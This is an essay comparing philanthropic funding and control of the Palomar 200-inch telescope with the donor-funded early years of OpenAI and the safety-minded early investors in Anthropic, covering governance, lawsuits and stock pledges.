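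The 200-inch disk still took several attempts. Corning planned to pour it in January 1934, but the equipment was not ready. In February, part of the melting furnace's iron frame burned and contaminated the glass, which delayed the work another month. Corning poured the disk again later that year, and in January 1935 it was still in the annealing kiln, held at a constant temperature before the long cooling began. Corning had hoped to finish the whole series within 30 months, by October 1934, so the delay was small by the project's standards. In 1936, a train took sixteen days to carry the disk to Pasadena.

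The boards' money also paid for methods that other observatories could use. Hale reported that by the end of 1932, several observatories planning telescopes of 80 to 120 inches wanted Corning to make their disks. John Strong, a physicist at Caltech, developed a way to coat mirrors with aluminium, which tarnishes far more slowly than silver. After he coated the mirror of the 36-inch Crossley telescope at California's Lick Observatory, it reflected about 50 per cent more light. In February 1935 his team coated Carnegie's 100-inch mirror on Mount Wilson.

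### The patron's influence

Although the boards had no formal part in running the project, Mason took a close interest in it. Letters from 1935 at the Rockefeller Archive Center show him recommending people, proposing experiments and discussing the design with Hale. He thought well of C. S. McDowell, a naval captain he had known during the First World War, and Hale's council put McDowell in charge of the mounting and dome. Mason also wondered whether vibration might shorten the annealing of glass. He admitted he knew nothing about it, but Millikan assigned someone to try.

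Mason was also interested in automatic guiding. A telescope has to follow a star as the Earth turns, and in the 1930s an observer made the fine corrections by eye. Mason suggested that McDowell consult Vannevar Bush, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, about an electrical system that could make these corrections more quickly. The guide stars would often be so faint that even the 200-inch mirror would collect only four millionths of an erg of energy from them each second. Bush thought this was about the limit of what was possible.

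Mason presented Caltech's budget, so his advice was hard to ignore. He had $10,000 added to Caltech's request for 1935, and the board released $128,347 that year. But he used his position mainly to encourage spending on expert opinion before the council settled the design. He assured Hale that there was "no disposition on our part to question expenditures" for that purpose. The council still made the decisions. Corning sought the council's consent before pouring the 200-inch disk, and the council considered whether to pay three engineers $1,500 to compare designs for the mounting. When Millikan thanked the Navy for McDowell's services in January 1935, he wrote that Caltech was responsible for the enterprise.

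These letters are between friends who wanted the same telescope, so they cannot show how the boards would have behaved in a serious dispute. The closest example is the 1928 argument over the site, in which the trustees accepted Hale and Rose's plan.

Mason's later career made the division between patron and owner less clear. He left the presidency of the Rockefeller Foundation in 1936, joined Caltech's board of trustees, and led the Observatory Council after Hale's death in 1938.

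### Carnegie's access to Caltech's telescope

The Carnegie Institution had promised to help build the telescope, but its astronomers had no legal right to use it. In January 1934, as Corning prepared to pour the mirror disk, Day asked Mason for a private conversation about the consequences of success. Day wrote that some of the matters involved "personal factors" that he did not want to put on paper.

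According to Mason's memorandum of their meeting, the International Education Board had made its pledge on the understanding that Caltech would own the observatory but that the telescope should be available to qualified astronomers generally, and to the Mount Wilson staff in particular. Mason and Day agreed that sharing some staff between the two observatories would be desirable, although no earlier commitment required it. Day promised to tell Mason if anyone planned to run the observatory in a way that broke the understanding. The Institution's astronomers thus faced a form of instrument dependence, and Day, a senior colleague, sought help from the patron. Mason had some leverage because the General Education Board had yet to pay most of its pledge.

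The two organisations later reached a formal agreement, which was in effect by the telescope's dedication in June 1948. Caltech's *Administering Two Observatories* describes its terms. A single director, Ira Bowen, would run both Mount Wilson and Palomar. A committee would plan the research, with Mason and two others representing Caltech, and Bowen, Adams and Edwin Hubble representing the Carnegie Institution. Every astronomer on either staff could use the equipment at both sites.

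Hubble and his colleagues therefore got at Palomar much of what they had on Mount Wilson. They did not work for the telescope's owner, but they held half the seats on the committee that planned its use, and Bowen, who had directed Mount Wilson since 1946, chaired it. In return, the Carnegie Institution provided an experienced staff and let Caltech's astronomers use its 60-inch and 100-inch telescopes. The agreement entitled only the two staffs to use the Palomar telescope, so Mason's wider principle that it should serve qualified astronomers generally still depended on the committee's goodwill.

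### Paying to run it

In 1928 Caltech promised to pay for the observatory's operation, but it did not yet have all the money. Shapley understood at the time that Robinson, the banker on the Observatory Council, would provide for the running costs. When the telescope was ready twenty years later, Caltech had a $1 million endowment for operations and was seeking another $4 million.

If an endowment earned 4 per cent a year, a plausible rate, $1 million would produce $40,000 annually and $5 million would produce $200,000. But $5 million was more than three-quarters of what the Rockefeller boards had spent on building the observatory. A donor would have needed over $11 million to give astronomers both a telescope and the means to use it indefinitely, and the Rockefeller boards had deliberately paid only for the telescope.

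Under the 1948 agreement, each institution took the main responsibility for the expenses of the observatory it owned, the Carnegie Institution for Mount Wilson and Caltech for Palomar. The existing staffs would operate both observatories until Caltech could raise enough money to hire more people. Carnegie would therefore pay for some of the work at Palomar through its staff's salaries, in addition to whatever Caltech could pay from its endowment and other funds. Carnegie had not received the Rockefeller grant, but it was now helping to cover costs that the grant did not. The joint operation lasted until 1980.

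## OpenAI from 2015 to 2019: a leading AI laboratory funded by donations

OpenAI was one of the world's leading AI laboratories while it ran on donations. It began in December 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to build safe AI and spread its benefits widely. Donors paid for its researchers and computing until March 2019, when it created a company that could take investors' money. This is the closest counterexample to the claim that philanthropy never paid for frontier models, although OpenAI spent most of its effort on making AI more capable and only part on safety.

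Much of the evidence comes from a legal dispute. Elon Musk, a co-founder and the largest early donor, sued OpenAI in 2024, and OpenAI responded by publishing emails between the founders. It chose which emails to publish, blacked out some passages and added its own commentary. The emails are good evidence of what people wrote at the time, but the commentary presents OpenAI's side of the dispute.

### A billion dollars announced

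Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of the other founders, had planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought this would make OpenAI sound "hopeless". He suggested announcing a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever others did not. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2025) gives a total of about $137 million in the first four years, roughly a third of it from Musk. OpenAI received about a seventh of what it had announced. It seems to have had no agreement for the $1 billion comparable to the one Caltech signed for the Rockefeller boards' $6 million.

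Estimates of Musk's own giving range from about $38 million to $100 million. In 2023 he claimed to have donated $100 million (Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*). His lawyer later gave a figure of about $45 million (Fortune, 2025). By the 2026 trial, OpenAI's figure was $38 million (Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk testified to roughly the same amount, which he said consisted of quarterly donations and rent for OpenAI's offices (Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). A pre-trial report in The Republic put his giving at $40 million, mostly through donor-advised funds (charitable accounts whose grants the donor recommends), plus four Tesla cars.

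None of these accounts explains why the totals differ. Both $38 million and $40 million are consistent with "less than $45 million", and the difference between them may depend on how each side counted the rent and the cars. The rent is particularly hard to value as a gift because Musk had leased the building himself and was liable for the whole lease, and his company Neuralink used it too, according to TechRadar. His direct donations, which Courthouse News describes as quarterly payments of $5 million, stopped in 2017, but he kept paying rent until 2020.

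OpenAI's researchers also subsidised it by working for less than they could earn elsewhere. Brockman offered ten of them a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted. The Chronicle of Philanthropy attributes this to the appeal of a nonprofit that had promised not to race competitors at the expense of safety.

### Open Philanthropy's seat on the board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work jointly with one other director. OpenAI has said it received "more than $90 million" from donors other than Musk. If that figure includes the whole grant, Open Philanthropy supplied up to a third of it.

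Open Philanthropy made the grant mainly to gain influence. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied by proposing the larger arrangement. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected general support for OpenAI to do some good by itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It wanted to be closely involved with one of the few organisations that employed top researchers, advanced the state of the art and explicitly aimed to build AI that would transform society. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, clearly fitted this description.

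Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for spending so much more on OpenAI than on its other AI grantees. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than a group that worked only on reducing risk. It also considered ten-year plans very unreliable, and thought a close relationship with OpenAI would help it respond to events. Karnofsky intended to visit about once a week and encourage alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

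People at the two organisations already had close personal ties. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei (later a founder of Anthropic) and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. They shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this when it announced the grant. These ties made a productive partnership more likely, but they made it harder for Open Philanthropy to judge OpenAI impartially.

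The seat let Karnofsky vote, see OpenAI's plans and argue regularly with its leaders. The published terms mention no veto, no right to name his successor, no claim on OpenAI's models or computers and no promise that outside safety researchers could use them. At Palomar, the Rockefeller boards had taken no seat on Caltech's council but had tied their money to one telescope, whereas OpenAI could spend Open Philanthropy's general support on whatever it liked.

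### Why OpenAI needed more GPUs

On 12 June 2017, three months after the grant, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever emailed Musk and Brockman to say that the laboratory needed ten times as many GPUs within a month or two. OpenAI (2024) published this email and a longer one from 12 July in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

Sutskever argued that a laboratory can use its GPUs either to run many experiments side by side or to run one big experiment quickly. He believed that 95 per cent of progress came from big experiments that finished quickly. Until shortly before he wrote, a large cluster did not help with these, because nobody could make many GPUs work efficiently on the same training run. Google could try more ideas than a university, but it could not run a much larger experiment in the same time. Academic researchers therefore had the same "effective compute" as industry.

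To train one model on many GPUs, engineers divide the work among the chips and repeatedly combine the results. This requires the chips to exchange a lot of data, and if they spend too long waiting for one another, adding more of them barely speeds up training. By 2017 several groups had largely solved this problem. Facebook had trained an image-recognition model on 256 GPUs in a specially configured cluster with fast connections, and training speed rose almost in proportion to the number of GPUs.

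Sutskever also thought that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. When experiments take longer, he argued, researchers struggle to keep everything in their heads and improve on the last attempt. This limit on time makes the number of GPUs a limit on the size of the experiment. Suppose that a training run requires *W* GPU-days of work, and that *N* GPUs share it with efficiency *e*, where *e* = 1 means that no effort is wasted. The time it takes is

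*T* = *W* / (*eN*), and so the largest run that fits into time *T* is *W* = *eNT*.

When one run could use only a few GPUs, *N* was small for everybody, no matter how many chips they owned. Once a run could spread across hundreds of GPUs, the owner of the biggest cluster could run the biggest experiment. With perfect efficiency, 256 GPUs can do in ten days what would take a single GPU seven years. Sutskever estimated that the cluster a laboratory needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger.

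He compared the position to that of physicists, who cannot find out how the universe works with too small a particle accelerator, however clever they are. Hale had made a similar case to the Rockefeller boards for a telescope larger than the Hooker.

OpenAI had 600 GPUs in July 2017. Sutskever wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, and estimated that they would require no more than $12 million in capital and $5–6 million in running costs over the following year. If the capital was for the 4,400 additional GPUs, that is about $2,700 each. Donors could plausibly have paid for this expansion. Musk's quarterly donations and Open Philanthropy's grant together came to $30 million a year, although OpenAI also had to pay 55 staff and planned to hire many more.

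Donations funded work that put OpenAI near the front of the field. In August 2017 its system beat the world's best players at a one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2. Brockman later ranked this result with DeepMind's AlphaZero as one of the two major demonstrations of working AI systems in the previous five years. He was judging his own laboratory's work, but Open Philanthropy had also placed OpenAI alongside DeepMind before the Dota result. The Dota system could play only one game, so it was a frontier model in a narrower sense than the language models that came later.

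OpenAI's problem was the cost of remaining a leading laboratory. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, another of Google's AI groups, had around 100,000 GPUs, twenty times as many as OpenAI would have after its expansion. He expected OpenAI's spending on hardware to grow exponentially every year. His goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at most kinds of intellectual work. He had "reason to believe" that it would need less than $10 billion in hardware. Ten billion dollars was more than 70 times what donors gave OpenAI in its first four years.

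The $10 billion estimate is evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believed when they began to doubt that donations would be enough, but it was not a reliable forecast. In the same email, Sutskever wrongly predicted that hardware for this kind of AI would become ten times faster every year for four or five years, a gain of 10,000 to 100,000 times, and that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years.

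### The search for billions

Musk had questioned the nonprofit structure from the start. In November 2015 he suggested an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit. On 13 July 2017, the day after Sutskever's email, Brockman reported that Musk thought the nonprofit structure had been right early on but might no longer be. Brockman said he and Sutskever agreed. A week later Brockman proposed that OpenAI remain a nonprofit until the end of the year, become a for-profit company for research and hardware in 2018, and eventually turn into a government project.

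The founders could not agree on who would control the company. Musk wanted to hold a majority of the shares and be chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman told him that the plan could leave him with absolute power over AGI. Nine minutes later Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was just paying for them to create a start-up. He withheld his money, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and operations. Musk later testified that he had begun to lose confidence in Altman and Brockman during these talks, and that his share of the company should have reflected that he was its largest backer.

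Whichever account is fairer, one donor was able to put the laboratory's payroll at risk during a negotiation. Mount Wilson had also depended largely on one man's fortune, but Carnegie had given his money to an endowment controlled by trustees. A quarrel with Carnegie could have kept Hale from building his next telescope, but the astronomers would still have been paid.

In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on a path to "certain failure" relative to Google. The only remedies he could see were a major expansion of OpenAI, which would require far more donations, and a major expansion of AI research at his car company, Tesla. Brockman replied that wealthy people were willing to donate to OpenAI, but that they had a "very large appetite" for investing in it. He added that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, because its duty should be to humanity. OpenAI published Brockman's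 email in its own defence, but the email also shows that he had not given up on the nonprofit six months after proposing to replace it.

Musk left the board in February 2018. That December, Altman told him that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth. Altman was also arranging for OpenAI to rent computing from Microsoft instead of Google. OpenAI had its own data centres too, but even as a nonprofit it did not own all the computing it used. Musk answered "Sounds good" the same day, but on 26 December he emailed Sutskever and Brockman separately that raising several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

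OpenAI uses the email of 26 December to argue that Musk knew a nonprofit could not raise the necessary money. Musk did not write that the billions had to come from investors, although it is hard to see which donors could have provided them. According to Altman's message, the laboratory had enough money to continue for some time at roughly its existing scale. Its leaders turned to investors because they wanted to keep up with Google.

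### Control after 2019

The new company, OpenAI LP, was "capped-profit", meaning that investors' returns had a fixed upper limit. The nonprofit's board governed it, and Altman later wrote that the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it. In its terms, OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", according to Courthouse News.

The nonprofit transferred its staff and intellectual property to the company in exchange for a stake in it. Musk's later complaint centred on this transfer, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Microsoft eventually invested $13 billion in the company. The donors had given their money to the nonprofit, so they had no shares in what that money had built.

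OpenAI made this change within the three years of Open Philanthropy's grant, so the board seat did not keep it a pure nonprofit. But keeping it one was never among the grant's stated aims, and the nonprofit board, which included Karnofsky, still controlled the company.

The change soon affected outside researchers. OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 without publishing the source code, the first time it had done so, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Stella Biderman, who went on to lead the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, objected that a model's developers should not control who can study it. Her objection was an early complaint about instrument dependence, directed at a laboratory that donors had founded.

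In November 2023, the nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive. He returned within days, and directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their seats, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyers pointed to Microsoft's role in the reversal. The directors had the legal power to choose the chief executive, but they could not make their choice last. A single board seat, such as the one that came with Open Philanthropy's grant, would have offered even less protection in a serious conflict.

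OpenAI changed its structure again in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Musk had asked a court to block an earlier plan, arguing that the attorneys general of California and Delaware might never approve it, but the court refused. In a court filing, OpenAI (2026) describes the plan it announced in September 2025 as "substantially different" from the earlier one.

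The foundation's stake was about 26 per cent and Microsoft's about 27 per cent, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* (2026). Both SmartAsset and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) report that the foundation kept control of the business. It cannot outvote the other shareholders, so its control must rest on special rights, such as the power to appoint directors. In *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, Goldman (2026) more cautiously describes a restructuring after which the nonprofit's board no longer had sole control of the for-profit arm. The events of 2023 cast doubt on how far any such rights would hold if investors and managers opposed their use.

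The foundation is now very rich on paper. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing for 2025. The foundation began that year with about $14 million on hand and ended it with $140.2 billion in equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares, which made it the largest charity in the United States by assets. The total is more than 1,200 times what donors gave OpenAI in its first four years, although investors' money also produced much of the growth.

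The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.02 per cent of those assets. Its giving has since increased. In December 2026 the Chinese business site TMTPost (2026) reported that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the previous eight months. If Manifund's estimate of $250 million for AI safety in 2026 is right, the foundation is one of the field's largest funders. The laboratory that donors built now helps to pay for safety research through the foundation, but the foundation's wealth depends on the value of the company whose models many safety researchers examine.

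### Musk's lawsuit

In his suit, Musk claimed that his donations to OpenAI had created a charitable trust, which legally binds the recipient to use a gift for a particular purpose. He said he had given the money on the conditions that OpenAI would be open source and would remain a nonprofit. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found the evidence unclear but allowed the claim to go to trial, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. She also ruled that Musk could sue even though he had given the money through an intermediary.

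The evidence for these conditions came from informal messages. In 2015 Altman asked Musk for $30 million over five years. Musk replied that they had to discuss governance first, because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later Altman described his plan for a "pure play" nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the donations were not specific enough to create a trust and that OpenAI had spent them years earlier. At Palomar, by contrast, the General Education Board's lawyer negotiated the wording of the conditions before Caltech received the money.

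On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, so they never considered whether there had been a trust. Claims of breach of charitable trust had to be brought within three years. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), OpenAI argued that the deadline had passed because Musk's direct donations ended in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was incomplete, or at least unknown to him, until Microsoft's 2023 investment, which he said had removed the caps on profit.

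The jury's verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims as untimely. The court therefore did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had breached one, and it did not have to put a dollar value on a breach. A witness for Musk had just begun to explain how he traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to the donations when the jury returned.

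Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the date by which he should have sued was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. In July 2026 Musk's company xAI appealed to the same court in a separate trade-secrets case against OpenAI, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), published that summer, mentions only Musk's promise of an appeal in the charity case.

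## Anthropic: donors concerned with safety as shareholders

Anthropic was a company from the start, so its early backers received shares, unlike OpenAI's early donors, who received none in the company that grew out of their gifts. Several of Anthropic's early backers were also major donors to AI safety. Their money helped pay for frontier models, and as investors they could hope for a return.

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in early 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's business now is. The purpose stated in Anthropic's first certificate of incorporation is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (Willison, 2026).

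### The investors of 2021 and 2022

On 28 May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million. Jaan Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the nonprofit Center for Emerging Risk Research. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Schmidt all fund organizations that make grants for AI safety. Anthropic said it would spend the money on "computationally-intensive research" into large AI systems that people could understand and steer. The sum was nearly as much as donors had given OpenAI in its first four years.

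Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025), an Estonian report, puts the company's value in that round at $623 million. The investors therefore bought between 17 and 20 per cent of Anthropic, depending on whether the valuation included their investment.

Anthropic's second round, in 2022, was much larger, raising $580 million from a group led by Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Two of his colleagues took part, as did Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. FTX supplied $500 million, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute, or 86 per cent of the total. Bankman-Fried was then a leading funder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which uses of money do the most good and has long regarded AI as a serious risk. Anthropic had about 40 staff and planned to build "large-scale experimental infrastructure".

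The two rounds raised $704 million. By June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, so these early investors had provided about 0.5% of its capital. Their money mattered more than this share suggests, because it paid for the company's first models.

### What became of the stakes

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and Bankman-Fried is serving a 25-year sentence for fraud. His company's stake in Anthropic, about 7.8 per cent by early 2024, passed to the bankruptcy estate. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* reports that the estate agreed to sell most of the stake. A fund linked to the government of Abu Dhabi agreed to pay nearly $500 million, more than half the total, and the trading firm Jane Street nearly $100 million. Most of the stake that a prominent safety donor had bought went to investors with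 no particular connection to safety, and the proceeds went to FTX's creditors.

Tallinn has kept at least some of his shares. The size of his original holding is not public, and he told Estonian journalists that later funding rounds had diluted it considerably. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* still named him as an investor in November 2026, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public.

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. In Forbes India's *Change agents*, Tuna says they wanted to put any significant return back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The magazine valued the stake at about $500 million in mid-November 2025. Anthropic's valuation was $183 billion that September, and investors were discussing one of $300 billion by December, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing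 for IPO* (2025). At the $1.5 trillion valuation Anthropic reached on its stock market debut, the stake would have been worth roughly $2.5 billion to $4 billion, less any dilution.

The transfer prevents Moskovitz and Tuna from profiting personally. Part of the conflict remains, because the nonprofit will have more to give away if Anthropic's share price rises.

Philanthropists bought some of the Anthropic shares that the FTX estate sold. The Chronicle of Philanthropy wrote that Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, bought its stake "with the explicit goal of maintaining ethical commitments". ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* reports that Omidyar Network paid $1.5 million, the Ford Foundation $5 million and the Nathan Cummings Foundation $1 million. Together they bought less than one per cent of what the estate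 sold.

The two accounts of this purchase seem to differ on its size. Omidyar Network (2024) reports that the three buyers together bought just under 50,000 shares, while ImpactAlpha reports just under 250,000. Fidelity's funds paid about $30 a share in the same sale. At that price, 250,000 shares cost $7.5 million and 50,000 cost $1.5 million, so the smaller number is probably Omidyar Network's own portion.

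### A share compared with title

A shareholder owns part of a company, and the company owns the model. Tallinn's shares in Anthropic did not entitle him to a copy of the weights of Claude, the company's family of models. He could not lend Claude to a university or assign a researcher time on Anthropic's chips, whereas the Carnegie Institution could lend the Hooker telescope and assign researchers time on it.

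Anthropic does not own all the computers it uses either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic must pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years. Google and Amazon, two of its largest suppliers, are also its largest outside shareholders.

An ordinary share carries a claim on the company's value and usually a vote, but at Anthropic the vote is weak. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes the classes of stock. The public buys Class A shares, which have one vote each. The seven founders jointly control a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, both hold Class N shares, which have no vote except where the law requires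 one. Those two companies were due to own about 28 per cent of Anthropic together after the public offering, so even a very large investment does not necessarily bring control.

Omidyar Network and its partners had no special agreement with Anthropic to make up for their small holding. They hoped for regular conversations with the company, and their main request was that workers have a say when employers introduce AI. Mike Kubzansky, Omidyar Network's chief executive, said they were "under no illusions" about their influence. A couple of foundations declined to join the purchase because they doubted it would achieve anything when Anthropic already had so much money.

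Andrea Armeni, a writer on alternative forms of company ownership, was more hopeful. In ImpactAlpha's *How impact investments in Anthropic can strengthen responsible innovation in tech*, he argues that such investors can have "an outsized voice" and help hold a public benefit corporation to its promises. They can raise questions that other shareholders would not. But their last resort is to sell, and selling a $7.5 million stake would have little effect on a company in which Amazon had invested $4 billion. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, by contrast, had come with a board seat.

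### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has given a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to elect and remove its Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. The Trust's five trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they also advise its board and leaders. Anthropic (2026) describes the Trust as an independent body that helps the company achieve its public benefit mission. Trustees appointed in 2026 include a former justice of California's Supreme Court and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who has worked in observational cosmology.

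The Trust has more formal power over Anthropic than any of the early donors had, but the founders can limit it. According to thezvi, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. If the group that holds the Class F share has fewer than three founders for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share lapses and the Trust would matter more. Thezvi still regards the Trust as a good governance body and "not an AI safety body", a judgement as much about its members and conduct as about its legal powers.

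The Trust can help researchers outside the company only indirectly. The directors it elects could tell Anthropic's managers to open its models to more people. But the Trust itself can only choose directors and give advice, and neither power gives an outside researcher a right to use Claude or a way to appeal if the company refuses. Carnegie's astronomers, by contrast, had seats on Palomar's planning committee. METR's employee-level access to Anthropic's models came from an agreement with the company.

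### Why a safety organisation would build frontier models

Anthropic's founders could have started a nonprofit that studied other people's models. Anthropic argues in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its ability to do effective safety research "depends on building frontier models", and that commercial success greatly helps to pay for them. It adds that it must be a viable competitor to encourage a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer.

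When Anthropic announced its 2022 funding round, it pointed to its research on sudden changes in the performance of large language models as they grow. If an ability can appear abruptly at a certain size, a researcher who studies only smaller models may miss the dangers that come with it. This is a good reason for safety researchers to want access to frontier models, but not by itself a reason to build them, since the owner of an existing model could let outsiders study it.

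A better reason in the 2022 plan was that Anthropic wanted to develop models with safeguards built in during training, so that they would need less correction afterwards. Nobody can test this approach on a finished model, even with full access to its weights. The researcher has to control the training run, which in practice means working for the organisation that pays for it. But some safety research needs much less. Anthropic's early progress in reverse-engineering how models work came from small models.

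The financial part of the argument has held up well. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure. Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Much of the computing presumably served customers, so the $9 billion is not the cost of safety research, but no safety donor could have paid for a laboratory on this scale.

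Critics object that Anthropic intensified the race to build powerful AI by adding another strong competitor. Its prospectus partly supports them. On thezvi's reading, the core of the business plan is to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not. It is willing to slow down only if the whole industry does. Tuna herself describes "immense competitive pressure" to make AI more capable as quickly as possible, and says that managing the risks will require coordination between companies and countries.

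Anthropic's defenders can reply that the race would have happened anyway, and that ordinary venture capitalists would have funded such well-known researchers if Tallinn and Moskovitz had refused. If so, the donors' investments changed little beyond earning them some goodwill and a return they could spend on safety. The reply is convincing for the later rounds, when Amazon and Google were investing billions, but harder to assess for 2021. Tuna recalls that Moskovitz invested "before it was obvious that these [AI] labs would make money", which suggests that commercial investors might have offered less or asked for more control. Even if the early investors made no difference to Anthropic's survival, their names may have reassured recruits who worried about safety.

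The other main objection concerns revenue. When Amazon invested in 2023, Jai Vipra predicted that Anthropic would struggle to avoid Amazon's influence. Vipra is a former fellow of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. In the institute's *Amazon's Partnership with Anthropic Shows Size Matters in the AI Industry*, she says the deal shows that "productization has taken over". Dario Amodei's answer, which Semafor reported in December 2025, is that businesses want models they can understand and control, so the commercial and safety aims coincide.

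Amodei is right about many everyday failures, since few customers want a model that ignores instructions. Safety and profit conflict when safety requires a company to delay or withhold a profitable model. Vipra's particular fear is less serious because Amazon has no ordinary voting rights, but the need for revenue can put pressure on the company even if no shareholder does. Most of Anthropic's cloud contracts cannot be cancelled, and it has to earn enough to pay for them whoever controls the board.

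### Stock promised to charity

Anthropic's rise in value has made the stock that shareholders have promised to give away very valuable. All seven founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the public offering price. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports TechCrunch's estimates for three other sources. TechCrunch used a later price of about $95 a share, so the table converts its estimates to the offering price of $83.

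| Source | Approximate shares | Value at $83 | Share of company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | 1,350 million | $112 billion | 8% |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 850 million | $71 billion | 5% |
| Company's matching of employees' gifts | 550 million | $46 billion | 3% |
| Employees' pledges | 240 million | $20 billion | 1% |
| Total | 2,990 million | about $250 billion | 18% |

The total is close to Anthropic's own figure of roughly 20 per cent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The total may count some shares twice if the employees' pledges include the founders'.

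Charities hold only a small part of this stock so far. The founders and employees still have most of what they pledged, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Anthropic wholly owns the Public Benefit Fund, which is a company, as The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* explains. If the board agrees, the fund can receive another 2 per cent of the shares each time Anthropic's value rises by a further 50 per cent.

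The gifts will transfer little control. Anthropic matches employees' donations with non-voting Class N stock. Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO* found that Dario Amodei can still vote 4.6 million shares that now belong to donor-advised funds. Another class of stock gives extra votes on certain special matters to employees who pledge shares to charity, but not to the charities.

Anthropic has described the fund's possible uses in broad terms, including large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people whom AI has harmed. Its first commitment is $200 million to study the effects of AI on workers. These examples do not include computing for outside safety researchers. The fund cannot pay for lobbying or political campaigns. In Fortune (2026), DeVaan, who researches the giving of the very rich, objected that the public should decide AI companies' obligations, rather than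 letting the companies define "their altruistic mandate" themselves.

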